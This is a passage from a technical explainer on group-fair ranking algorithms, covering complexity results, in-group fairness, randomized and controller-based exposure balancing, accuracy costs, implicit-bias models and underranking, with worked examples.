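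Relaxing the problem doesn't make it much easier. Celis and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where a valid list exists from cases where every list exceeds some ceiling by more than a given constant factor. Even when the supply condition guarantees a valid list, getting within a factor of roughly Δ/log Δ of the best value is NP-hard, so the factor of Δ + 2 is close to the limit. *Individual Fairness under Varied Notions of Group Fairness in Bipartite Matching* (2022), which deals with assigning items to platforms, reports that checking feasibility with floors alone is also NP-hard when items can belong to several groups.

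All these proofs allow the number of groups to grow with the problem. But a hiring tool with a few fixed attributes has a fixed number of types, so the dynamic program runs in polynomial time, though the polynomial may be too large to be practical.

Overlapping groups are also much easier to handle when they are nested, as software engineers are within engineers, than when they cross, as gender and age groups do. Ando and Yokoi's greedy method covers nested groups, and *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) gives an algorithm that draws random rankings for them.

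The case Δ = 2 appears to be unsettled. The hardness proof doesn't carry over, because its teams of three become pairs, and fast algorithms for finding pairs with nobody in common have existed for decades. Celis and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and Parletta and Napoli still listed a fast exact method for Δ = 2 as future work in 2024. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (2017) proves that choosing a committee is NP-hard with only two labels per candidate. But its rules can allow none or three members with a given label while forbidding one or two, whereas the bounds of Celis and colleagues always allow every number in a range.

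### Who loses a place within each group

With disjoint groups, nobody loses a place to a lower-scoring member of their own group, but this can happen when groups overlap. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) gives an example with 12 candidates for a committee of four. Each letter below stands for one candidate and is followed by their score.

| | White | Black | Asian |
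|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A 99, B 98 | E 91, F 91 | I 87, J 87 |
| Women | C 96, D 95 | G 90, H 89 | K 86, L 83 |

The committee must have two men, two women and at least one person of each race. A, B, G and K have the highest total score, 373. This committee includes the best two men, who are also the best two White candidates. It leaves out the top two Black candidates, the top two Asian candidates and the top two women, C and D, whose places go to women who score 90 and 86. Choosing A, C, E and K instead gives a total of 372 and includes the best man, the best woman, the best White candidate and one of the two best Black candidates.

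Yang and colleagues call it in-group fairness when a group's places go to its best members. They measure it in two ways. One divides the group's lowest accepted score by its highest rejected score. The other takes the group's members in score order and, at each accepted member, divides the total score of those accepted so far by the total score of all members so far. The lowest of these fractions is the group's result. In the 373 committee, the first woman accepted is G, so the fraction for women is 90 / (96 + 95 + 90) = 0.32.

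| Group | A, B, G, K (total 373) | A, C, E, K (total 372) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Men | 1 | 0.66 |
| White | 1 | 0.67 |
| Black | 0.33 | 1 |
| Asian | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The table places E ahead of F, who has the same score. Giving up one point of total score shifts part of the loss from women and Black candidates to men and White candidates. It does not help Asian candidates, and D (95) is still rejected while K (86) is accepted. The simpler ratio of lowest accepted to highest rejected score rises only from 0.90 to 0.91 for women.

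The pattern arises because one person can satisfy two minimums. K counts as both a woman and an Asian candidate, and G as both a woman and a Black candidate, so choosing them leaves two places free for the top scorers, A and B. The minimums that force a change are those for groups with lower scores, so these groups are also more likely to have their best members passed over.

To spread the loss more evenly, Yang and colleagues add minimum levels of in-group fairness to the bounds and solve the problem as an integer program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve. They first raise in-group fairness for the worst-off group as far as possible, then for the next worst-off, and so on. Solving an integer program can take exponential time in the worst case, but their slowest run finished in a few minutes.

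One experiment used 5,110 people from a US survey of medical spending, scored by their number of trips for medical care. For lists of 20 to 100 people, the bounds required every prefix to include eight racial groups and two age groups in roughly their population shares. Before balancing, in-group fairness was below 0.1 for some groups. It was lowest for young people and American Indians, whose scores were comparatively low. Balancing raised the lowest fairness values but left White respondents significantly worse off on the cumulative measure, especially in longer lists.

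The other experiment ranked 51 US computer science departments by number of publications, with bounds on size and region. Small departments and those in two southern regions had the lowest in-group fairness.

| Loss of total score | Medical survey | Computer science departments |
|---|---|---|
| From the group bounds | 28–34% | 11–20% |
| Further loss, balancing the simple ratio | 3–7% | 1–3% |
| Further loss, balancing the cumulative measure | 1–5% | 0–9% |

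Most of the loss came from the group bounds, and balancing usually added much less. The percentages depend heavily on the scores. Counts of medical trips and publications have no upper limit, so replacing one very high scorer can greatly reduce the total, whereas relevance scores in a search tool often lie close together. The totals also don't account for position, so they aren't comparable with NDCG.

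### The methods side by side

The table uses m for candidates, n for positions, r for groups and q for types. The last four methods come from Celis and colleagues. The guarantees for the first three methods assume that no group runs out of members, and the exposure limits apply to the standard attention curve.

| Method | Input | Guarantee | Steps after sorting | Overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
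| Largest exposure deficit | Target shares and attention weights | Exposure within 0.5 of target for two groups, 0.83 for three and 1.08 for four | nr | No |
| DetGreedy | Target shares | Every ceiling; every floor with up to three groups; highest NDCG under the floors with two | nr | Only as separate combinations |
| DetConstSort | Target shares | Every floor; every ceiling with two groups | Up to about n²/2 swaps | Only as separate combinations |
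| Greedy under ceilings | Monge values and ceilings | Highest value | m + nr | No guarantee, but close to the best in tests with Δ = 2 |
| Minimum-cost flow | Monge values, floors and ceilings | Highest value | n²m log m | No |
| Dynamic program | Monge values, floors and ceilings | Highest value | mr + qrn^q | Yes, if there are few types |
| Approximation | Nonnegative values, ceilings and enough candidates at each position | At least 1/(Δ + 2) of the highest value, with ceilings exceeded at most twofold | (m + n)r | Yes |

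## Can a single list give every group its share of attention?

If a list contains two equally good candidates, one must still rank above the other, and on the standard attention curve the upper one gets 61.3% of the exposure and the lower one 38.7%. Groups with several members can come closer to their targets. In the running example, the order A A B B B A does this, but only by leaving group B out of the top two positions. The problem is worse for individuals, and Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, conclude that no single ranking can give everyone a fair share of attention.

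A service that produces many lists can balance exposure across them instead. It can draw each list at random, with probabilities that give every group its target exposure on average, or it can track each group's deficit and correct it in later searches.

### Drawing the list at random

Singh and Joachims replace the single ranking with a table of probabilities, in which P_ij is the chance that candidate i appears at position j. A candidate's expected exposure is then the sum of the attention weights, each multiplied by the chance of holding that position. For the running example, the problem is

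$$\max \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, s_i\, w_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B}\sum_j P_{ij}\, w_j \;=\; 0.4 \sum_j w_j$$

where s_i is the candidate's score. The probabilities for each position must also add up to 1. In the original version, the same is true for each candidate, because everyone appears somewhere on the list. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends the method to lists that are shorter than the pool, such as six places for ten candidates.

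The objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Other fairness rules also work if they have this form. Singh and Joachims also use rules that make each group's exposure or expected clicks proportional to its average relevance.

With one exposure target and two groups, the solution can be found by hand. Give every member of B the same bonus and sort. As the bonus grows, B's exposure rises in jumps:

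- With a bonus just under 0.07, the list is A B A B A A, and B gets 32.1% of the exposure.
- With a bonus just over 0.07, B's best candidate (0.88) passes A's best (0.95). The list becomes B A A B A A, and B gets 43.3%.

No bonus gives B exactly 40%, but B gets 40% if the second list is shown 70.5% of the time and the first 29.5%. This mix is optimal because both lists have the highest possible total when B's bonus is 0.07, and the bonus adds the same amount to every mix that gives B 40%. The mix has an average NDCG of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for A A B B B A.

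The program's output is a table of probabilities, so one more step turns it into actual lists. The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition does this as follows:

1. Find a ranking that uses only cells with a positive probability.
2. Give that ranking the smallest of those probabilities, and subtract it from each cell the ranking uses.
3. Repeat until the table is empty.

In the example, the 0.95 candidate is first with probability 0.295 and second with probability 0.705, while the 0.88 candidate is second with probability 0.295 and first with probability 0.705. Everyone else has a fixed position. Two lists produce these probabilities when A B A B A A is shown with probability 0.295 and B A A B A A with probability 0.705. A full ranking of N candidates never takes more than (N − 1)² + 1 lists, or 26 for six candidates.

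In a version of Singh and Joachims's six-applicant example, a mix of two rankings gave men and women the same average exposure and lowered the position-weighted total of scores by 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031. Some targets are impossible even when exposure is averaged over several rankings. For example, three women in a list of six get at most 64.5% of the exposure, even if they always hold the top three positions.

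The program has one unknown for each candidate-position pair, so it becomes slow for large pools. Yang, Xu and Ai (2023) add in *Vertical Allocation-based Fair Exposure Amortizing in Ranking* that the program assumes one set of scores for all users, which rules out personalized lists.

A newer alternative to re-ranking trains the scoring model itself to produce random rankings. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that adds random noise to each score and then sorts. Its training method works with any objective that depends smoothly on expected exposure, and it converged considerably faster than earlier methods.

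### Fair averages and lopsided lists

A system can be fair to groups on average without producing a single fair list. *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which a system tosses a coin to choose one of two groups and shows a recruiter that group's top ten candidates. Each group averages five places, but no recruiter ever sees a mixed list. Researchers call a guarantee that holds on average ex-ante fairness, and one that holds for every list ex-post fairness.

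The linear program can produce something similar. Suppose everyone in A scores 0.9 and everyone in B scores 0.8. The expected total then depends only on how much exposure each group gets, so every mix that gives B 40% of the exposure is equally good. One such mix shows A A A A A A 48.4% of the time and B B B B A A the rest. To exclude these lists, the service needs limits on each list as well as on the average.

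Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022), in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, draw only from lists that meet a lower and an upper bound on each group's number of places. They trust the order within each group but not comparisons between groups, because scores may understate one group's merit. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose the group counts at random, with every permitted combination equally likely.
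2. Choose an arrangement of those counts at random, again with equal chances.
3. Fill each group's positions with its best members, in order.

They prove that only this distribution satisfies three conditions: each group keeps its own internal order, every permitted combination of counts is equally likely, and, given the counts and the positions above, any two groups are equally likely to occupy two neighboring positions in either order.

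In the running example, LinkedIn's floor and ceiling allow B two or three of the six places. The method picks each count half the time, so B averages 2.5 places, or 41.7%. Its average share of exposure is also 41.7%, because every position is equally likely to go to B once the count is fixed. This holds for any attention curve, which is useful when nobody knows the true one. Choosing two places with probability 0.6 and three with probability 0.4 would meet the 40% target exactly but break the rule that all permitted counts are equally likely.

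The method does not use scores to choose between groups, but its average NDCG is 0.987, the same as for the largest-deficit method, because the scores in this example are close together. Individual lists vary much more, with B's exposure at 22.5% in A A A A B B and 64.5% in B B B A A A, although both meet the bounds. The paper also extends the method to bounds on prefixes, which would exclude such lists. Without prefix bounds, drawing an exact sample takes a number of steps proportional to the number of groups times the square of the list length, so it is practical for a page of results.

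The 2023 paper uses this sampler in training a ranking model. The sampler first draws a permitted assignment of groups to positions, then fills each position at random from its group, favoring higher-scoring members. Drawing ordinary random rankings until one meets the bounds is simpler but can be far too slow, because the number of attempts may grow exponentially with the number of groups.

### Carrying deficits from one search to the next

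Random lists balance attention only by chance, over many rankings. A service can instead order the next list to make up for imbalances in the last one. Biega and colleagues call their goal equity of attention, which means that the total attention each person receives over a series of rankings should be proportional to their total relevance.

If we scale attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1 per list, the two equal candidates from earlier are each due 0.5 of the attention. After the first search, one has received 0.613 and the other 0.387, so the first is 0.113 ahead and the second 0.113 behind. Repeating the order would double both errors, while swapping the candidates would remove them, so the method swaps them and then keeps alternating.

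For each new list, the method chooses the order that minimizes

$$\sum_i \left| A_i - R_i \right|$$

where A_i and R_i are the person's attention and relevance so far, including this list. A second rule requires the list's NDCG to stay above a chosen level. At a level of 1, only people with tied scores can change places. The choice is an integer program, since each person either holds a position or doesn't. The number of yes-or-no variables grows with the square of the number of people, so Biega and colleagues narrow the pool before solving it.

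If individuals receive attention in proportion to their relevance, so do groups, but a group's share may differ from an outside target. In the running example, B has 38.6% of the total relevance in the pool, so it would receive 38.6% of the attention, not the 40% target.

Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, replaced the integer program with a sort. Their method, FairCo, is a proportional controller, a device from engineering that makes a correction in proportion to the current error. It adds a bonus to the scores of any group that is behind. Morik and colleagues measure each group's exposure against its relevance, which the system learns from clicks as it runs. With fixed targets in place of relevance, B's bonus is

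$$\lambda \left( \frac{E_A}{p_A} - \frac{E_B}{p_B} \right)$$

where E_A and E_B are the groups' total exposure in all earlier lists. If the result is negative, A gets the bonus instead.

Suppose the same ten candidates appear in every search and λ is 0.01, the value Morik and colleagues use. The first search has no bonus, so the list is A A A B A B. A gets 2.518 units of exposure and B gets 0.787. Dividing by the targets gives 4.196 and 1.967, a gap of 2.229, so B's bonus in the second search is 0.022. That lifts B's 0.88 candidate over A's 0.90 one and B's 0.84 candidate over A's 0.86 one. The gap still grows to 4.042, and in the third search a bonus of 0.040 is just enough to lift B's 0.88 candidate over A's 0.92 one.

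| Search | B's bonus | List | B's share of exposure | B's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A A A B A B | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 0.022 | A A B A B A | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.040 | A B A A B A | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 0.053 | A B A A B A | 30.8% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 0.066 | A B A B A A | 32.1% | 28.9% |
| 6 | 0.077 | B A A B A A | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| 7 | 0.072 | B A A B A A | 43.3% | 33.0% |
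| 8 | 0.068 | A B A B A A | 32.1% | 32.9% |

From the fifth search on, the controller mostly switches between the two lists that make up the linear program's solution. With half the λ, it eventually uses only those two. The controller finds the critical bonus of 0.07 by trial and error, without solving the linear program.

B never fully recovers the exposure it lost at the start. A bonus of about 0.07 requires a standing gap of about 7, which leaves B short by roughly 1.75 units of attention. But this shortage stays about the same as total exposure grows, so after 100 searches B's average is only about half a percentage point below 40%. A larger λ would shrink the standing gap but could make the lists swing back and forth.

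Morik and colleagues prove that the average gap shrinks in proportion to one over the number of searches, for any positive λ. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so once a group's bonus is more than 1 above another's, all its members rank above the other group's, and the gap between the two groups can't widen. The total gap therefore never exceeds 1/λ plus the most that one list can add. The proof assumes that placing a group on top doesn't leave it further behind. An 80% target for B would violate this assumption, because B's four members can hold at most 77.5% of the exposure.

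In tests on simulated readers of 30 news articles and on film ratings from 10,000 people, FairCo greatly reduced unfairness with a small loss of NDCG. A version of the linear program did no better and took much longer to compute. The simulated users followed the same attention curve that the controller assumed, so these tests don't show what happens when the curve is wrong.

### Controllers in 2026

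FairCo treats all scores as equally reliable. Chinta, Tran and Katukuri (2026), in *FARE*, developed a controller at JPMorganChase that makes larger corrections where the scoring model is less certain. It tracks each content category's share of first place and adjusts the category's predicted click rate by

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{target} - \text{share so far}) \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\text{time remaining}}$$

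where σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and α sets the overall strength. The targets are two-sided, so categories that are behind get a bonus and those that are ahead get a penalty. Corrections also grow as the deadline approaches. The published formula counts the remaining time in lists shown, which would make the correction less than a millionth at the start of a test with 100,000 lists. A usable implementation would need a larger unit, such as a fraction of the whole period.

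The results below are from synthetic data with five categories, each due 20% of first places. The error is the sum of the five categories' distances from that target.

| Method | Error | Estimated loss of engagement |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.247 | 0% |
| Always put the largest deficit first | 0.000 | 11.74% |
| Move categories over their quota to the bottom | 0.073 | 9.89% |
| FARE's controller | 0.024 | 2.64% |

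The controller removed 90.3% of the error with less than a quarter of the loss caused by always serving the group with the largest deficit. With predictions trained on logs from a short-video service, it removed 91.8% with an estimated loss of 0.19%. No users saw the new rankings, so both losses are the model's estimates. The controller differs from the quota method in both correcting gradually and using uncertainty, so comparing the two can't show how much the uncertainty term helps.

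Balancing first place is also easier than balancing exposure over the whole list. When Chinta and colleagues counted every position, weighted by the logarithmic curve, the reduction on the video data fell from 91.8% to 49.6%. Unequal targets of 10% to 30% were less of a problem, and the reduction for first place was 83.0%. The controller failed when they added a strong second goal, variety among content types, and the error rose to 0.632, well above the level with no correction. Every candidate appeared in every list, so the tests don't cover a large catalog in which most items are never shown.

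Another 2026 study, *The Attention Market* (Xu, Mo and colleagues), compared online re-rankers more broadly. It ran five existing methods in more than 20 settings and found that their relative performance varied widely. The study's own method, ManifoldRank, subtracts a penalty from each group's scores and updates it after every user. The penalty is larger for groups that have already received a lot of exposure. The correction is stronger for users with broad tastes and weaker for users whose scores favor a few items, because changing those users' lists reduces accuracy more.

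On seven datasets with 11 to 117 groups, Xu and colleagues tuned every method to keep NDCG above 99%. ManifoldRank was the fairest in 41 of 42 comparisons, but its margins varied. They measured inequality with an index that is 0 when all groups receive the same amount. On an online-shopping dataset, ManifoldRank's lists of ten scored 0.707, compared with 0.762 for the next-best method. On a dataset of computer games, the scores were 0.6608 and 0.6612. Both results are far from equal, so allowing a 1% loss of accuracy produced only limited balance. ManifoldRank is designed to even out groups' totals, weighted by score, so it would need changes to meet separate exposure targets.

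All of these controllers work without knowing who will arrive next. A service that sends recommendations by email knows its users in advance, so it can choose better items for first place. Yang, Xu and Ai fill first place for every user before moving on to second place. In their example, three items are each due two of the six places across three users' lists. Completing one user's list at a time uses both places due to the third user's favorite item before that user's turn, and the average NDCG for first place is 0.989. Filling first place for everyone gives each user their favorite, which raises that NDCG to 1. The conflict moves to second place, and the NDCG of the full lists falls from 0.989 to 0.984.

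### Many searches or one

Both approaches need many comparable searches, but a controller's error shrinks faster as searches accumulate. In the running example, the random mix has a typical error of about half a point in B's average exposure after 100 searches, roughly the same as the FairCo controller. After 10,000 searches, the random mix's error is about 0.05 points and FairCo's is about 0.005, because random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of searches.

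A controller suits a news feed or a shop, where one provider's items appear thousands of times a day and each appearance matters little. It is riskier for jobs because it treats attention in different searches as interchangeable. A group could be ranked low in searches for surgeons and make up the deficit in searches for cleaners. Keeping a separate record for each occupation would prevent this, but each record would cover fewer searches and take longer to balance.

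Random lists work well when several people each search the same pool once. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis describe companies that use the same recruitment system to fill similar jobs. With a fixed ranking, every company sees the same people at the top, so they may all interview the same few candidates even if the list has equal numbers from each group. Random lists spread the chance of an interview across more candidates, without needing a record of past searches. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random choice to the user's identity, so that a recruiter who repeats a search sees the same list.

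If an employer runs only one search for one job, no later list can make up for a group's exposure deficit. A random draw can still give two equal candidates the same chance of first place, but the employer sees only one result. The group balance of that result depends on limits within the list, such as a minimum and maximum for each group at every position or a cap on the running deficit.

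## How much accuracy does group balance cost?

Any limit on group shares within a list can push a lower-scoring candidate above a higher-scoring one. The resulting loss of accuracy is usually measured as the drop in NDCG. In the running example, the drop ranges from 0.07% with DetGreedy to 1.3% with the largest-deficit method. These drops are small partly because the scores are close together and the 60/40 target matches the pool. With other scores and targets, balancing the groups can leave NDCG unchanged or lower it substantially.

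### What sets the cost

Suppose groups A and B each have 800 candidates, and the scores in each group fall from 1.000 in steps of 0.001. Score order takes equal numbers from both groups, so a 50/50 target costs nothing. A target of 80% for B forces some members of A off the list. The first exchange is almost free, because the two candidates nearest the cutoff have nearly the same score. Each later exchange removes a stronger member of A and adds a weaker member of B. If x places change hands, the list's total score falls by about

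$$\frac{x^2}{1000}$$

so twice as many exchanges cost four times as much.

If every score in B is lowered by 0.1, score order fills the first 100 places from A alone, and even a 50/50 target reduces the list's total score. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the list's total score, counting every position equally.

| Scores | Target for B | List of 10 | List of 100 | List of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
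| Same in both groups | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same in both groups | 80% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| B lower by 0.1 | 50% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| B lower by 0.1 | 80% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 17.4% |

Correcting a score gap has proportionally less effect on accuracy in a longer list. In any list of 100 or more places, ranking by score includes 100 more members of A than of B. A 50/50 target therefore moves 50 places from A to B, and the loss stays at 2.5 points however long the list is. But when the target is far from a group's share of the pool, the number of places moved grows with the list. For example, if both groups have the same scores, a target of 80% moves three places in a list of ten and 300 in a list of 1,000.

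NDCG gives more weight to the top of the list, and DetGreedy has to balance the first ten places of a long list as well as the whole list. When group B's scores are 0.1 lower and the target is 50/50, these two factors raise the accuracy loss for a list of 1,000 places from 0.4% to about 0.7%.

Real score gaps can be much wider. In the medical survey described earlier, the group bounds cost about 30% of the total score.

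### Simulations with up to ten groups

Geyik and colleagues compared LinkedIn's four algorithms on simulated candidates. They avoided search logs because position bias makes it hard to tell from clicks how useful a different order would have been. Simulation also let them test more groups, such as the nine combinations of three genders and three age bands.

The simulation used 100,000 random targets for each number of groups from two to ten. Each target was made by drawing one random number per group and scaling the numbers to add up to 1. The simulation then gave every group 100 candidates, with scores drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and ranked the top 100. It repeated this ten times per target, for a million ranking tasks for each number of groups.

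DetGreedy had clearly the highest NDCG. It fell below the minimum group counts only with four or more groups, and did so more often as the number of groups rose. DetConstSort had a slightly higher NDCG than DetCons and DetRelaxed, but a slightly worse NDKL. These three had nearly equal MinSkew@100 results, all better than DetGreedy's. All four algorithms balanced groups much better than ranking by score alone. Geyik and colleagues concluded that no single algorithm was best and that a service should test the trade-off on its own users.

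Every group's scores came from the same distribution, so ranking by score already gave the groups roughly equal shares. The simulation therefore measured only the accuracy lost in moving from equal shares to a random target. For two groups, that loss is about 6% of NDCG on average, by the arithmetic above. A score gap between the groups would increase the loss. Because the two-group lists take half the pool, a gap of 0.1 would add little, but a gap of 0.5 would roughly double the loss of total score. The simulation is a good guide to how the four algorithms compare, but it understates how much accuracy a service would lose to group balance if its model scores one group lower.

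### Can a better scoring model avoid the cost?

A service could instead train its model to produce scores that already lead to balanced lists. Singh and colleagues, who proved in June 2026 that scoring items separately can miss the best trade-off, also measured the shortfall. They value a ranking at α times its usefulness minus (1 − α) times the disparity between the groups. With lists of nine equally relevant items from two groups, every scoring rule falls short of the best rankings by an average of at least 0.05 × (1 − α). In simulation, the shortfall was about six times as large, reaching 0.30 when only disparity counted. (The paper's text places the 0.30 at α = 1, where its own formula gives zero.)

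Another test measured disparity across many queries, each with eight items drawn from five types.

| Method | Usefulness | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Score order | 13.36 | 0.45 |
| Best scoring rule without disparity | 11.75 | 0 |
| Best order for each query | 13.21 | 0 |

Removing the disparity lowers usefulness by 12% with a scoring rule and by 1.1% when the order can depend on everything in the query. The last row comes from a linear program that covers every possible query and order, so it shows what is achievable in principle, and a greedy method may do worse. The paper's results are inconsistent when usefulness has 80% or 90% of the weight, because the scoring rule's overall value is slightly better than the program's, which should be the optimum.

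Singh and colleagues then tested the methods on real data. One dataset covers 4,534 criminal defendants with risk ratings from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The researchers ranked ten defendants at a time, grouped by race, using a model's estimates of those ratings. Greedy selection and beam search mostly achieved better trade-offs than a trained scoring model, but the difference disappeared as the weight shifted entirely to usefulness. Both methods also did better than the trained model on German credit records.

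On film ratings, greedy selection did about as well as the trained scorer when its prediction model explained 9% of the variation in ratings, and better when the model explained 11%. A re-ranker can switch to a better prediction model without changing the balancing step, whereas a scoring model that combines accuracy and group balance needs retraining.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, that re-ranking gives worse trade-offs because the underlying model learned without any regard for fairness. They also object that a re-ranker needs to know everyone's group at search time. Their method trains the model to balance the top K results. On film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, it had a higher NDCG than rival methods at the same level of disparity, for K from 50 to 200.

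All of those competing methods also addressed fairness during training or ignored it, so the experiment does not test the claim about re-ranking. It also does not contradict Singh and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues calculate exposure from scores instead of positions, and Singh and colleagues say their conclusions do not cover such measures. The objection about group labels does apply to every method that re-ranks by group.

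### When the scores understate one group

So far, a lower NDCG has counted as a loss, which assumes that the scores are accurate. If the scores underrate one group's candidates, a balanced list can have better candidates than the list ranked by score alone, even though its NDCG is lower.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when this happens for the Rooney Rule. The rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002, requires a team to interview at least one minority candidate for a head coaching job. In the model, a committee picks two finalists. It judges the majority group correctly but divides the true potential of every minority candidate by a factor β. Potential follows the same distribution in both groups, and the chance that it exceeds t is

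$$t^{-(1+\delta)}$$

This is a power law, in which a few people are far better than the rest, as with citation counts or record sales. A smaller δ makes the top candidates stand out more.

If the committee would have picked two majority candidates, the rule replaces its second choice with the best minority candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan derive an exact condition under which this raises the finalists' expected potential in a large pool. With δ = 1 and groups of equal size, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.85 for β, the factor by which the committee undervalues minority candidates. The rule raises expected potential if β is above that threshold and lowers it if β is below.

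With δ = 1 and a minority group less than a quarter the size of the majority, the rule lowers expected potential however biased the committee is. In this distribution, the second-best majority candidate has half the expected potential of the best one, and so does the best candidate from a pool a quarter of the size. The best candidate from an even smaller pool is therefore a worse replacement on average. Choosing more finalists can turn a harmful rule into a helpful one, but never the reverse.

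*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extended the model to ranked lists. If bias shrinks every score in a group by the same factor, the order within the group is still correct, and only the mix of groups in each prefix is wrong. Requiring every prefix to contain at least as many members of that group as it does in the true ranking therefore recovers the full true value of the list.

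Nobody knows those counts in practice, but they can be estimated if true quality has the same distribution in both groups. The group's expected count in the top k is then its share of the pool times k, which is a proportional floor. Celis and colleagues prove that when quality is evenly spread, such floors recover nearly all of the lost value in long lists, even if nobody knows how large the bias is.

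One study used the scores of 384,977 students who took the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Women made up about a quarter of the students and averaged 21.2 points, compared with 30.8 for men. The first simulation treated exam scores as students' true value and modeled an employer who undervalued women by a half or three-quarters. With this bias, requiring a minimum share of women, up to their share of the pool, raised the true value of lists of 100 students. When the employer had no bias, the requirement lowered the value only slightly unless the minimum was very high.

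A second simulation assumed that the exam understated women's ability, so it raised their scores to make the men's and women's averages equal. With 10,000 places, floors of 11% to 19.4% for women increased the average true quality of those admitted, but a proportional floor of 25% reduced it. Men's scores were more spread out, so men still held more than a proportional share of the highest scores after the correction. The size of the correction was an assumption that can't be checked from exam scores alone.

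Balance may also reduce the bias itself. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) models a panel that revises its estimates after seeing how its chosen candidates perform. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) argues that when people face more than one bias, limits should apply to combinations of groups, such as women from a particular minority.

### When the scores are less certain for one group

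A model's predictions can be right on average for each group but distinguish individuals much better in one group than in another. Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, describe a college with 500 places, 10,000 majority applicants and 2,000 minority applicants. The model has plenty of data on the majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It cannot tell the minority applicants apart, so it gives each of them a 10% chance. About 990 majority applicants and 200 minority applicants are qualified.

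Suppose staff read files in ranked order and admit every qualified applicant until the class is full. The expected results are as follows:

| Order of review | Files read | Majority admitted | Minority admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By score | 556 | 500 | 0 |
| In proportion to group size | 652 | 489 | 11 |
| Equal fraction of each group's qualified applicants | 1,302 | 416 | 84 |

The minority group makes up 17% of all applicants and 17% of qualified applicants. Even when 17% of the files staff read come from this group, it gets only 2% of the places, because staff must read ten minority files to find one qualified person.

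Rastogi and Joachims propose the rule in the last row: at every point in the list, each group should have had the same fraction of its qualified members reviewed, as far as possible. Their algorithm, also a greedy re-ranker, adds up the probabilities that the candidates placed so far from each group are qualified, then divides by the total for the whole group. It next places the best remaining candidate from whichever group would leave the two fractions closest together. They prove that the algorithm finds close to the highest possible number of qualified candidates at every list length, given the amount of imbalance it leaves.

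Reviewers have to read more than twice as many files as they would in score order. The drop in accuracy is much smaller in another example from the paper, which has 25 candidates for a medical trial. On average, the top four include 3.3 eligible people in score order, 3.2 under a proportional rule and 3.0 under the new rule.

The method assumes that the probabilities are right on average within each group and that reviewers judge accurately. If the model understates every probability in a group by the same factor, the ranking stays the same, because the factor cancels out of the group's fraction. If it understates some members' probabilities more than others, the fractions are wrong, and the group can get too many or too few of the top places. A floor based on pool share does not depend on the probabilities, but it ignores differences in certainty. The choice between the method and the floor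 depends on how accurate the probabilities are within each group. A service can check this only by reviewing a sample of people from each group, including some with low scores.

### How far one person can fall

NDCG adds up gains and losses over the whole list, so it can change little even when one person drops a long way. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020), in *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, measure the worst drop for any individual. A list has an underranking of γ (gamma) if nobody's new position is more than γ times their original one. In the running example, DetGreedy moves the 0.90 candidate from third to fourth, an underranking of 1.33. The largest-deficit method moves the same candidate to fifth, an underranking of 1.67.

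Some rules make large drops unavoidable. Suppose a group may hold at most 40% of each block of the list, and the top n candidates all belong to it. Fitting them in takes at least n/0.4 places, so the last of them falls from position n to position 2.5n or lower. In general,

$$\gamma \ge \frac{1}{c}$$

where c is the smallest maximum share that the rules allow any group, including maximums implied by the other groups' minimums. If a group can hold at most 10% of the list, someone may fall to ten times their original position.

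Gorantla and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps everyone within this limit when the rules apply to successive blocks:

1. It spreads out the original ranking and leaves gaps. With blocks of ten and a 40% maximum, the top four candidates stay in the first block and the next four move to positions 11 to 14.
2. It fills the gaps from the top with the best later candidates whom the group rules allow.
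3. It closes any gaps that remain, which only moves people up.

The guarantee requires a gap between each group's minimum and maximum, so it does not cover an exact 60/40 target. It also assumes the original ranking is correct. If that ranking places one group too low, part of the drop for a candidate from another group may only correct an earlier advantage.

The paper compares this algorithm with FA\*IR and the dynamic program of Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi on COMPAS and German credit data. In a ranking of defendants with black defendants as the protected group, the dynamic program had almost the same NDCG and group balance as the new algorithm but much worse underranking. FA\*IR had similar or better underranking but placed fewer protected candidates near the top.

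The comparison puts the dynamic program at a disadvantage because the experiment held it to a stricter rule. Its floors applied to every prefix of the ranking and were rounded up. Black defendants were 55% of the data, so a proportional floor reserved the first two places for them, and a top scorer from the other group could rank no higher than third. The new algorithm worked with blocks of 20 and did not have to reserve those two places. LinkedIn's floors round down, so they would not have reserved both places either.

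## What happened when LinkedIn put greedy re-ranking into use?

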